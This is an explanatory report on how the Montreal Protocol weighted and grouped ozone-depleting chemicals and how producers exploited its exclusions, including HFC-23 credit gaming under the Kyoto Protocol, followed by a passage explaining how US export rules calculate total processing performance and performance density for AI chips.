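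The scientists at the April session recommended treating all the very long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals as one group to avoid that kind of gap. World production of CFC-114 and CFC-115 was very low, but both gases last a long time and have high ODPs. If the treaty capped only CFC-11 and CFC-12, industry could switch to CFC-114 and CFC-115, and the ozone layer would be little better off.

The argument seems to have worked, because by the end of the session the delegates agreed in general to freeze CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113, and bracketed CFC-114 and CFC-115 in the draft to decide on later. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, called the agreement to consider the substances in combination a major advance, but the EEC's representative cautioned that its proposals covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12. All five CFCs were in the group when countries signed the protocol in September.

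The weights circulated with the US draft differ from those in the treaty. CFC-12 had a weight of 0.86 in the draft and 1.0 in the treaty, CFC-114 had 0.60 and 1.0, and halon-1211 had 10 and 3. For the two CFCs, the draft weights are closer to the 2022 scientific estimates, which are 0.75 for CFC-12 and 0.53 for CFC-114.

### Why halons have their own group

At the April session, the United States representative called for a freeze on a single total of all fully halogenated substances, including halons, "weighted collectively" by their capacity to destroy ozone. The treaty instead put the three halons in a separate group, Group II. The session reports record no explicit reason for this, but they record several difficulties that a separate group would ease.

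One obstacle to covering halons was legal. The Soviet Union held that halons were not chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and the definitions from UNEP's scientific advisers did little to settle the matter. The advisers classed halon-1211, which contains chlorine, fluorine and bromine, as a fully halogenated chlorofluorocarbon, but they put halon-1301, which has no chlorine, in a wider class. In April one delegate argued again that the group had no mandate to regulate anything except CFCs, and Tolba agreed to ask the Governing Council for a wider mandate. Two months before the signing, UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) still had "and Other Ozone Depleting Substances" in brackets in its title.

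The halons' weights were also hard to settle. In December 1986 the scientists used 1985 emissions to put the halons' effect at about 10 per cent of the combined effect of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Shares presented at the February session work out at about 26 per cent, using production and counting the two main halons equally. The April table gives about 17 per cent, with halon-1211 weighted at 3. Production and emissions differ for halons because most of the gas sits in fire extinguishers for years. The scientists also warned that a halon's ODP rises with the amount of chlorine already in the stratosphere, so the correct figure would depend on how well the limits on CFCs worked. Putting halons and CFCs in separate groups keeps errors in the halons' weights out of the CFC total.

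The two families also needed separate caps because their timetables differed. According to McDonald, countries had to hold the CFC group to 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of those levels by July 1993 and 50 per cent by July 1998. They only had to freeze halons at 1986 levels, from January 1992. A month after the signing, a British minister told Parliament that CFC consumption would halve by the end of the century and halons would stay at their 1986 level (Hansard, 1987).

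If halons and CFCs had shared a cap and the CFC timetable, fire services would have had to bid against aerosol makers for allowances, and would have needed ten for each tonne of halon-1301. But a country with a large halon industry could have closed it and kept more of its CFC plants running. By the April figures, ending all production of the two main halons would have cut the combined total for CFCs and halons by about 12 per cent, roughly a quarter of a 50 per cent cut.

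### What countries could choose

Within a group, each country could decide what to cut. Suppose that in 1986 a country used 100 tonnes of CFC-12 in aerosol sprays, 60 tonnes of CFC-12 in refrigeration and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 for cleaning electronics. Its total was 100 + 60 + 40 = 200 ODP tonnes, and it had to reach 100. It could do so in several ways:

- End the use of CFC-12 in sprays and leave the rest alone.
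- Halve all three uses.
- End the use of CFC-113 as a solvent, which saves 40, and cut sprays by 60 tonnes.

This freedom helped some countries more than others. As McDonald pointed out, the United States had already made the cheapest cut by banning most CFC aerosols in 1978. Other countries could still make that cut. Austria told the April session that it expected its aerosol makers to voluntarily reduce their use of CFC propellants by about a quarter within a year.

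At Leesburg, several experts had expected overall limits to be more efficient than bans on particular products, because prices would steer the remaining gas to those who valued it most. Some supporters of flexibility had a stake in it. One speaker who argued against controls on a single source of emissions represented the Federation of European Aerosol Associations, whose members were the obvious target. But the economic argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Unlike a product ban, a cap on the total doesn't require officials to know which uses are cheap to give up.

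Negotiators found it harder to agree on what to count. McDonald confirmed that the treaty counts gas at the factory and the border because the gas's users were too scattered to monitor, although less than 2 per cent of it escaped during manufacture. The EEC, which had large producers, wanted to control production, and its representative argued that gas that was never produced could not escape. At the December session a delegate objected that freezing production at 1986 levels would give existing producers a monopoly. In February another country observed that every term in the proposed formula except imports was zero for it.

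The Montreal Protocol capped both production and consumption as a compromise. The 1987 text also let one party transfer part of its calculated production to another for "industrial rationalization", so that companies could close small factories that had become uneconomic and keep efficient ones going. Counting production in ODP tonnes made these transfers easy to measure, even if the receiving factory made a different CFC.

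### The HCFC cap and its share of past CFC use

By 1990 the parties had found the 1987 limits too weak. *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, a 1992 law-journal comment by Talbot, reports that atmospheric chlorine stood at about 3 parts per billion and would have reached 9 by 2050 and 12 by 2100 even with full compliance. Scientists wanted to bring it down to 2, the level at which they expected the Antarctic ozone hole to disappear. At their London meeting in 1990 the parties agreed to end production of the original CFCs and halons by 2000, and they added ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform to the controlled substances in three new groups.

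The HCFCs were harder to place, because industry needed them to replace the CFCs and they also destroyed ozone. A freeze at past levels would have failed, since few countries had used much of them. So when the parties capped HCFCs in 1992, they built the baseline for developed countries from two parts. Under Article 2F, the cap on consumption from 1996 is the sum of:

- the country's consumption of HCFCs in 1989, in ODP tonnes; and
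- 2.8 per cent of its consumption of the five original CFCs in 1989, also in ODP tonnes.

The parties first set the percentage at 3.1 and lowered it to 2.8 in 1995. Consider a country that consumed 10,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs and 200 ODP tonnes of HCFCs in 1989. Its cap is 2.8% of 10,000, or 280, plus 200, for a total of 480 ODP tonnes. The 280 from CFCs allow about 5,100 tonnes of HCFC-22 at the legal weight of 0.055, 2,500 tonnes of HCFC-141b at 0.11, or 14,000 tonnes of HCFC-123 at 0.02. A country that had relied on CFC-12 could replace about half its old tonnage with HCFC-22, and more if it chose gases with lower weights.

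Because part of the baseline in this formula consists of CFCs, an error that affects every HCFC equally no longer cancels out. For a country that used only CFC-12 and moved to HCFC-22, the errors in the two weights happen to roughly offset each other. If the 2022 scientific values replaced both legal weights, the CFC share of the baseline would allow about 5,500 tonnes of HCFC-22, close to the 5,100 that the law allows.

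The CFC share of a developed country's HCFC baseline is based on its 1989 CFC use, so cutting CFCs faster in the 1990s did not raise its HCFC limit. Developing countries have a simpler baseline, the average of their HCFC use in 2009 and 2010, with no share for CFCs.

Talbot describes a rule of thumb that sets the end date without using the weights. Scientists wanted chlorine back at 2 parts per billion by 2075, and they estimated that use of a gas should end two to three of its lifetimes before then. For a gas that lasts 15 years, that means a ban between 2030 and 2045. The treaty now ends HCFC production and consumption in 2030 for developed countries and in 2040 for developing ones.

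### HFCs and a different weight

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, contain no chlorine or bromine, so their ODP is effectively zero and an ODP-weighted cap would not limit them. But they are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to limit HFCs with the same kind of sum, weighted by global warming potential (GWP) instead of ODP. A gas's GWP is the heat that a given mass of it traps over a set period, here 100 years, divided by the heat that the same mass of carbon dioxide traps over that period.

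Under the second paragraph of Article 3, a country multiplies tonnes by GWP instead of ODP and gets a total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The Protocol assigns a GWP of 1,430 to the common refrigerant HFC-134a and 675 to HFC-32. A country that replaces 100 tonnes of the first with 100 tonnes of the second cuts its total from 143,000 to 67,500 tonnes. The parties kept the weighted cap but changed the weights because the harm they were limiting here was warming rather than ozone depletion.

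For most developed countries, the HFC baseline is average HFC consumption from 2011 to 2013 plus 15 per cent of the HCFC baseline, which includes 2.8 per cent of CFC consumption in 1989. The parties therefore had to assign GWPs to the CFCs in Annex A long after banning them. A tonne of CFC-12 used in 1989, with a GWP of 10,900, adds 10,900 × 0.028 × 0.15 = 46 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to a developed country's HFC baseline, equivalent to about 32 kilograms of HFC-134a.

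HFC-23 is in its own group. It is mainly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, and its GWP is 14,800. The treaty counts emissions of HFC-23, which it does not do for other chemicals. Under UNEP's current text, each country must count what escapes from each factory through leaks, vents and destruction equipment, and leave out what the factory captures.

### Why the weights fade as a cap approaches zero

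When the cap is zero, neither the weights nor the grouping of the chemicals matters. Every weight is positive and no quantity can be negative, so the sum Σ w·q can be zero only if every q is zero.

The choice of weights matters less as the cap falls. By the 2022 estimates, one legal ODP tonne of the original CFCs has a real ozone-depleting effect of between 0.53 tonnes, if it is all CFC-114, and 1.03 tonnes, if it is all CFC-113. A cap of 1,000 ODP tonnes could therefore permit anything from 530 to about 1,030 tonnes of real effect. At a cap of 500 the range is 265 to about 515, and at zero there is no range. These are outer limits, because no country used only CFC-114.

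The weights within the CFC group affected choices in developed countries for only six and a half years, from July 1989 to the end of 1995, because the parties agreed in 1992 to bring the phase-out forward again, to the start of 1996. They ended halon production in those countries at the start of 1994. In developing countries, the CFC weights affected choices from the 1999 freeze until the 2010 phase-out. After that, only the uses that the treaty excludes or exempts remained, and the definition of production mattered far more than any weight.

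The HCFC weights have nearly reached this point in developed countries, where the cap has been 0.5 per cent of the baseline since 2020, for servicing old equipment and a few other small uses. The parties have not planned to cut the HFC cap to zero. It falls to 15 per cent of the baseline in developed countries in 2036 and stays there, and the caps for developing countries stop at 20 or 15 per cent in the 2040s. Companies will keep choosing between refrigerants by their legal GWPs, and calculating GWPs over a different period would change the ranking of some refrigerants. HFCs that break down within a few years have much higher GWPs over 20 years than over 100.

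## How producers got round the weighted limits on ozone-depleting chemicals

By 2010 the caps on CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride had reached zero in every country, apart from small exemptions. Yet in 2024 countries reported 1,947,949 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals that no cap covers, according to the May volume of the *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), by TEAP, the technical experts who advise the parties. At their legal weights these come to 630,928 ODP tonnes, more than half the weighted total for 1985 in the figures scientists gave the negotiators in Geneva. Factories convert nearly all of this into other substances, but a few per cent leaks.

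Most of what follows was legal, and much of it was not planned as evasion, but the weighted total fell by more than the harm to the ozone layer did.

### Chemicals used to make other chemicals

The treaty's definition of production excludes any quantity used entirely as feedstock, meaning raw material for another chemical. HCFC-22 is used to make non-stick fluoropolymers, and HCFC-142b to make a plastic used in electric-car batteries. Carbon tetrachloride is used to make hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) and their chlorine-containing relatives (HCFOs), which are short-lived replacements for older refrigerants and foam-blowing gases. Countries must report feedstock quantities every year, but these do not count towards any limit.

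Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, trace the exclusion of feedstock use to two assumptions from the 1990s. TEAP estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5 per cent of what they made. It also expected feedstock use to shrink, because carbon tetrachloride was mainly used to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were about to be phased out. Instead, feedstock use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024.

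The loss rate of 0.5 per cent was wrong too. After 2010, air measurements still implied carbon tetrachloride emissions of several tens of thousands of tonnes a year, more than that rate could explain, even with leaks from old landfills and the carbon tetrachloride that forms as a by-product of making PVC. Scientists now put the loss of carbon tetrachloride at 4.3 per cent, with about 2 points from its production and 2.3 from its use as a feedstock in other plants. For the other feedstocks, Reimann and colleagues use 3.6 per cent, made up of 2.5 in production, 0.5 in distribution and 0.6 in conversion.

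The table applies those rates to the 2024 tonnages that TEAP published. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Feedstock | Tonnes in 2024 | Legal ODP | Estimated loss | ODP tonnes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC-22 | 990,395 | 0.055 | 3.6% | 1,960 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 343,035 | 1.1 | 4.3% | 16,230 |
| HCFC-142b | 314,881 | 0.065 | 3.6% | 740 |
| Methyl chloroform | 46,667 | 0.1 | 3.6% | 170 |

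Carbon tetrachloride accounts for 18 per cent of the feedstock tonnage and probably well over half of the ozone damage. TEAP gives only a range for CFC-113, the other large contributor, because too few countries report it. At the same rates, roughly 25,000 of the total 630,928 ODP tonnes would be lost each year, compared with about 3,000 at the rate the parties had assumed.

Reimann and colleagues projected how these losses affect the ozone layer. If plants go on losing the present share, chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073. If losses had dropped to 0.5 per cent in 2024, the date would be 2066. The seven-year gap has an uncertainty range of six to eleven years and depends on guesses about demand, above all for HFOs. It also assumes an immediate improvement that no law could have achieved, so part of the delay can no longer be avoided. The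 gap could also be larger, because some evidence puts losses of halon-1301 at 26 per cent. Reimann and colleagues did not find this evidence conclusive and used 3.6 per cent, but the higher figure would add another four years.

Feedstock emissions are one of several reasons for the ozone layer's delayed recovery. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes a study of why the expected recovery date moved from 2049, in a 2006 report, to 2066, in the 2022 assessment. The study found that changes in the models explain part of the delay and leaks from old equipment explain another part.

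Companies also do not normally report intermediates, which are chemicals that form inside a process and never leave it. The HCFC-21 that forms when a plant makes HCFC-22, for example, goes unreported. When companies isolated the same gas and used it in a separate process to make HCFC-225, they reported it as feedstock, though some of it can leak in either case.

The feedstock exclusion is a reasonable approximation per tonne. A company that stops selling HCFC-22 for air conditioners and sells it to a polymer maker instead cuts its count to zero and its eventual emissions by about 96 per cent. But the small error per tonne adds up over nearly two million tonnes. The parties could correct it without banning anything, by counting each feedstock tonne at its ODP times the share that leaks. A tonne of carbon tetrachloride would then count as 1.1 × 0.043 = 0.047 ODP tonnes, and a plant that cut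 its losses to 0.5 per cent would bring that down to 0.0055. This would require measuring the leaks at each plant.

Susan Solomon, one of the scientists who first linked CFCs to the ozone hole and a co-author of the Reimann study, told MIT that feedstock chemicals are "a bug in the system". The parties have urged one another to minimise feedstock emissions since 1990, but IISD reports that they postponed a decision on the subject at their November 2025 meeting.

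### Methyl bromide for quarantine

Methyl bromide kills insects, fungi and weeds, and farmers once used it mostly to sterilise soil. The parties have ended that use, and consumption fell by about 62,000 tonnes over 30 years as a result, by TEAP's count. They never limited fumigation for quarantine and pre-shipment, which covers logs, grain and fruit that cross borders, because a beetle in a shipment of timber can destroy forests on another continent.

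Countries reported using about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment in 2024, or 4,800 ODP tonnes. TEAP estimates that 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes of this reaches the air. The atmospheric concentration of methyl bromide fell for two decades, but the decline has slowed or stopped since 2019.

How much use falls under the quarantine exclusion depends partly on how countries classify it. The United States is the only party that classes soil fumigation before planting nursery crops as quarantine. Other countries treated the same practice as a controlled use and phased it out, though the classification makes no difference to the ozone loss. The American quantity was up to 1,476 tonnes in 2009 and seems to have declined since, but TEAP has no accurate recent figure.

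Some countries have shown that they can do without much of the remaining methyl bromide. China cut its use on wooden packaging from about 300 tonnes a year between 2012 and 2014 to 2 tonnes in 2023 by switching to heat. New Zealand went from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 by using another gas, phosphine, in ships' holds, stripping bark from logs and recapturing methyl bromide after use. Part of New Zealand's reduction is only a change in accounting, because some logs are now treated with methyl bromide on arrival in India, which counts towards India's figure. TEAP considers several alternatives at least as effective for pre-shipment treatments. It suggests that the parties limit the exemption for these treatments and concentrate on true quarantine.

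The declared figures may also be incomplete. TEAP cites a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues that found 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes of methyl bromide emissions a year in China with no known source.

### Solvents missing from the list

Any chemical not listed in the treaty's annexes, such as nitrous oxide, has a legal weight of zero. Solvent makers had the best opportunity to exploit this. The treaty phased out methyl chloroform and CFC-113, which factories used to degrease metal and clean electronics, and this left a large market for replacements.

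One candidate was n-propyl bromide, a solvent that contains bromine. In 2001 the parties noted a TEAP report that companies were marketing it "aggressively" and that use and emissions might reach about 40,000 tonnes in 2010. Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/7* asked governments to tell industry about the concern and urge users to limit the solvent to jobs that had no better alternative. Five years later, Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/11* asked for more specific information on its uses and emissions. The parties have still not added it to the annexes, and TEAP's May 2026 volume has no compelling new information on it.

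The effect of the projected 40,000 tonnes on the ozone layer is hard to estimate, because n-propyl bromide lasts only weeks in the atmosphere and its ODP depends on where it is released. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated an ODP of 0.013 to 0.018 for releases over the continental United States and 0.071 to 0.100 for releases in the tropics. The projected use would therefore amount to between about 500 and 4,000 ODP tonnes. A seller could truthfully quote the lower ODP in the United States while also selling the product in the tropics.

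Dichloromethane, an old industrial solvent and paint stripper that is also a raw material for the refrigerant HFC-32, is a much larger case. An, Western and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*, calculated that Chinese emissions grew from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 tonnes in 2019, about as much as global emissions grew over those years. Estimates of its ODP are around 0.01 to 0.02, so Chinese emissions in 2019 were equivalent to some 6,000 to 13,000 ODP tonnes, more than the world's declared quarantine use of methyl bromide.

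Dichloromethane's growth is hard to call evasion, because the chemical was not invented to escape the treaty and much of the growth would have come anyway as Chinese industry expanded. But the treaty has no mechanism that responds when an unlisted chemical reaches this scale. Canada's three-list proposal in the original negotiations would have provided one.

In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/4* (2024), the parties noted their scientists' findings on chlorine from short-lived gases, particularly dichloromethane, and asked for more information. The Ozone Secretariat has since compiled the information that countries chose to send. The parties disagree on whether they can go further. According to Africa Eco News' *Differences over interpretations of the Montreal Protocol dominate key talks*, many developing countries questioned whether the treaty covers short-lived substances, while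 developed countries pointed out that these substances do deplete ozone. Adding a short-lived substance to the treaty would require an amendment.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The best-documented case of producers adjusting their operations to suit a metric comes from a different treaty, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries earned a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in emissions they prevented, and companies and governments in rich countries could buy these credits to meet their own targets. The programme weighted gases by global warming potential rather than ODP.

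Plants that make HCFC-22 also produce some HFC-23, a waste gas that they used to vent. Kyoto gave HFC-23 a weight of 11,700, so burning one tonne earned 11,700 credits. Consider a plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 3 per cent as much HFC-23:

- 300 tonnes of HFC-23 × 11,700 = 3.51 million credits
- At an illustrative €10 a credit, that is about €35 million, or €3.50 for every kilogram of HCFC-22.

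In *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (*Nature*, 2007), the Stanford legal scholar Michael Wara calculated that the plants could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying HFC-23 as from selling the refrigerant. The credits expected by 2012 were worth about €4.7 billion, and installing and running the equipment to destroy the gas would have cost less than €100 million.

The programme's designers had foreseen part of the problem. They allowed credits only to plants that had been running between 2000 and 2004, and only for HCFC-22 output and waste rates up to each plant's past levels, with the waste rate capped at 3 per cent. Those limits stopped companies from building plants for the credits, but a plant below its limits still earned more credits for each extra kilogram of waste.

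Lambert Schneider (2011), in *Perverse Incentives under the Clean Development Mechanism*, compared the plants' own monitoring reports across periods. Some plants had produced more HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22 when they could claim credits for it than when they could not. He concluded that they appeared to have run the process to earn more. The reports cannot prove a manager's motive, but waste normally costs a plant money, and it is hard to think of another reason for a plant to become less efficient just when its waste becomes valuable.

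*Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found similar behaviour at plants in a sister programme for industrialised countries. All of the plants raised their waste gas to levels never seen before once producing more of it earned them more credits. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped accepting credits from HFC-23 projects in May 2013.

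The problem was that the scheme paid for reductions from a baseline that producers could raise. The weight of 11,700 was, if anything, too low, since the Montreal Protocol now uses 14,800. If the plants had been under a cap on HFC-23 with the same weight, every extra kilogram would have counted against their limit. The scheme may also have done some harm to ozone, because credits made HCFC-22 more profitable to produce. A developing country's later HCFC limit depends on its level in 2009 and 2010, when the scheme was very active, so any extra sales in those years would have raised the limit.

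The parties to the Montreal Protocol now require countries to report and limit HFC-23 emissions directly, but reported emissions are far lower than atmospheric measurements imply. The September volume of TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) puts the by-product emissions that countries reported for 2024 at 1,003 tonnes, and other known sources bring the total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes. Atmospheric measurements imply 14,000 tonnes, give or take 1,000. Even at its narrowest, the gap is about 9,500 tonnes, or 140 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The excess could come from plants that vent gas they claim to destroy, or from a source nobody has identified. In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali and, according to the Ozone Secretariat, adopted a decision that encourages countries to share observation-based emissions data and asks for more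 scientific analysis.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* that emissions of the gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, a quarter above their earlier level, although declared production was close to zero. A year later Rigby, Park and colleagues, in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*, used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The gas was most likely used in insulating foam. Global emissions fell sharply in 2019, after the Chinese government had begun inspections and closures. CFC-11 has an ODP of 1 and a cap of zero, so the measure and the limit were already as strict as they could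 be, and a different weight would not have revealed a factory that reported nothing. Monitoring stations detected the emissions, but the network still has gaps, and at the Kigali meeting the parties could not agree on arrangements for new stations.

### Whether anyone gamed the ODP itself

There appears to be no recorded case of a company designing a molecule so that its ODP understated the damage it did. The way ODP is calculated may explain this.

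A chemist can lower a gas's ODP by changing the chlorine or bromine atoms in its molecule, its lifetime, how readily it breaks up in the stratosphere, or its molecular mass. The first three also help determine how much ozone each molecule destroys, so lowering the ODP through any of them reduces the ozone loss too. For example, adding hydrogen or a double bond shortens the gas's lifetime in the atmosphere, which lowers both its ODP and the amount of ozone it destroys.

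Switching to a heavier molecule does not by itself get a foam maker round a weighted limit. The heavier molecule has a lower ODP per tonne, but the foam maker needs a certain number of gas molecules to fill the bubbles, so the heavier gas takes more tonnes. The mass cancels out when tonnes are multiplied by ODP.

Producers also have no control over the test. Any competent laboratory can measure how fast a gas reacts with hydroxyl, and every molecule of a compound is the same, so a company cannot submit a sample that scores better than the product it sells. A replacement still has to boil at the right temperature and be neither toxic nor flammable, which leaves few candidates. The American chip rules set thresholds that a product can be designed to fall just below, but a cap on a weighted total does not.

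HCFC-22 and hydrofluorocarbons are partial counterexamples. HCFC-22 depletes ozone soon after its release, so its 20-year ozone depletion potential is about two and a half times its steady-state value. The parties to the Montreal Protocol knew it was a stopgap. Switching to hydrofluorocarbons moved the harm from ozone to climate, until the parties capped them too.

The HFOs and HCFOs come closer, because an ODP describes a gas after release and leaves out what escaped while someone made it. HCFO-1233zd is a foam-blowing gas that has been replacing HCFC-141b, for which China issued no production quota in 2026. Its own ODP is almost zero. Makers start from carbon tetrachloride and use one molecule of it for each molecule of product, so a tonne takes at least 1.18 tonnes. If plants lose carbon tetrachloride at the average rate:

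- 1.18 × 4.3% = 0.051 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride lost
- 0.051 × 1.1 = 0.056 ODP tonnes

A tonne of HCFC-141b counts as 0.11 ODP tonnes. A foam maker who replaces it tonne for tonne with HCFO-1233zd cuts the counted amount to zero, but about half the ozone loss remains, or a little over a third if scientific ODPs replace the legal ones. This remaining loss comes from carbon tetrachloride used as feedstock, which the rule leaves out of the count. At a feedstock loss rate of 0.5 per cent, only about 6 per cent would remain. The ODP of HCFO-1233zd is correct for the chemical itself, and nobody chose it in order to hide carbon tetrachloride.

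## How total processing performance and performance density are calculated

Anyone with a chip's datasheet can calculate its total processing performance (TPP) with one multiplication. The formula is in the technical notes to Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, the entry for AI chips on the US control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction from February of that year, contains the complete entry. According to the Bureau, the January 2026 rule that set the line of 21,000 TPP for China and Macau uses the definition in the same notes.

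### The TPP formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The computation in AI models consists almost entirely of multiply-accumulate operations, in which a circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum (D = A × B + C). MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of these operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

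Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, has 432 units for this arithmetic. Each can perform 256 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles a second.

- 432 × 256 × 1.41 billion = 156 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, so MacTOPS is 156.
- 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992 TPP.

The datasheet gives 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 312 × 16 leads to the same place.

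The notes base the score on a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which is assumed to be the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, even though no real program keeps every unit busy on every cycle. BIS therefore doesn't have to choose a test program, and better software can't change a chip's score. However, two chips with equal scores can run the same model at quite different speeds.

### Bit length and the highest-scoring format

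A 64-bit number is far more precise than a 16-bit one. Engineers who simulate weather or explosions need that precision, but AI models mostly do not. Developers commonly train them with 16-bit arithmetic and run the finished models with 8 bits or fewer. Circuits for short numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip.

The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 624 trillion at 8 bits on the same silicon. Multiplying each rate by its bit length gives a score of 4,992 in both cases, whereas counting operations alone would give the chip two different scores. The technical notes include the example of a chip exactly on the 4,800 line, which could perform 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

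Speed and bit length do not always offset each other, because designers give some number formats much more silicon than others. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published peak speeds for the A100 and its successor, the H100, in the faster version that plugs into a server board. Speeds are in trillions of operations a second.

| Number format | A100 speed | A100 score | H100 speed | H100 score |
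|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 9.7 | 621 | 34 | 2,176 |
| 32-bit | 19.5 | 624 | 67 | 2,144 |
| 16-bit | 312 | 4,992 | 989 | 15,824 |
| 8-bit | 624 | 4,992 | 1,979 | 15,832 |

When the formats give different scores, the notes require the highest. Otherwise, a seller could present the H100 as a 32-bit processor with a score of 2,144, which would put it outside 3A090. The 16-bit score of about 15,800 is the one that matters for training.

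The technical notes also limit the calculation to "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip performs every multiplication. Many AI chips can skip multiplications by zero, and Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second on the assumption that half of the parameters are zeros. Using that speed would double the TPP to nearly 32,000. The correct speed is 989 trillion operations a second.

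### Performance density

Performance density (PD) is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a finished chip can contain several. The applicable area is the total area of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, including the parts of those dies that do no arithmetic. Non-planar transistors have a raised structure instead of lying flat on the silicon, and manufacturers began using them for logic chips at about the 16 and 14 nanometre generations.

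The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres and the H100's measures 814:

- A100: 4,992 / 826 = 6.0
- H100: 15,824 / 814 = 19.4

The H100 does more than three times as much arithmetic with slightly less silicon, partly because a newer manufacturing process fits more transistors into each square millimetre and partly because Nvidia doubled the number of multipliers in each unit.

Memory dies do not count towards the area, and neither do logic dies made on older, planar processes. Otherwise a designer could lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon. If old-process dies counted, adding 800 square millimetres of idle old-process silicon to an A100's package would cut its density from 6.0 to 3.1.

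### The current lines in 3A090

Items in 3A090.a face the strictest treatment, and items in 3A090.b face somewhat lighter treatment. A chip falls under .a or .b if it meets any one of the conditions listed for that paragraph.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
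| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The chart shows how these conditions fit together for chips meant for data centres.

```
 Performance
 density
               +-----------+-----------+-----------+-----------+
 5.92 or more  |  outside  |  3A090.a  |  3A090.a  |  3A090.a  |
               +-----------+-----------+-----------+-----------+
 3.2 to 5.92   |  outside  |  3A090.b  |  3A090.b  |  3A090.a  |
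               +-----------+-----------+-----------+-----------+
 1.6 to 3.2    |  outside  |  outside  |  3A090.b  |  3A090.a  |
               +-----------+-----------+-----------+-----------+
 under 1.6     |  outside  |  outside  |  outside  |  3A090.a  |
               +-----------+-----------+-----------+-----------+
                under       1,600 to    2,400 to    4,800
                1,600       2,400       4,800       or more

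                        Total processing performance
```

Below 4,800 TPP, a chip's classification can depend on its die area. A data-centre chip with 2,000 TPP is in 3A090.a if its applicable die area is 337 square millimetres or less, in 3A090.b if the area is between 338 and 625, and in neither if it is larger.

A die with a TPP of 4,800 and a performance density of 5.92 has an area of 811 square millimetres. That is close to the largest die that current lithography machines can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. A single die that scores much above 4,800 therefore nearly always has a density above 5.92 as well, as the A100 does. The 4,800 threshold matters most for chips that combine several dies. Two dies, each with a TPP of 2,500 and a density of 5, would fall under 3A090.b if sold separately, but under 3A090.a if a manufacturer put them in one package.

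These numbers date from October 2023, and the November 2026 rule does not seem to have changed them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of that rule describes changes to destinations, data centres and chip factories, but none to these numbers. Morrison Foerster's account and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) don't mention any either.

A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. It sets a limit of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre on the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of the stack or package. The paragraph applies to memory sold on its own. Once a manufacturer packages the memory with a processor whose main job is computing, only the processor's TPP and PD count towards 3A090.

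### Why BIS dropped chip-to-chip bandwidth

The first AI chip controls, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied to chips that had a processing score of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was calculated much like today's TPP. The data rate counted both directions and all of a chip's connections. Traffic to ordinary working memory did not count, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's table of the new entries, *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

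There was a good argument for including the connections between chips. When thousands of chips train one model, each does part of the calculation and has to exchange results with the others many times a minute, so a chip with slow links spends more time waiting.

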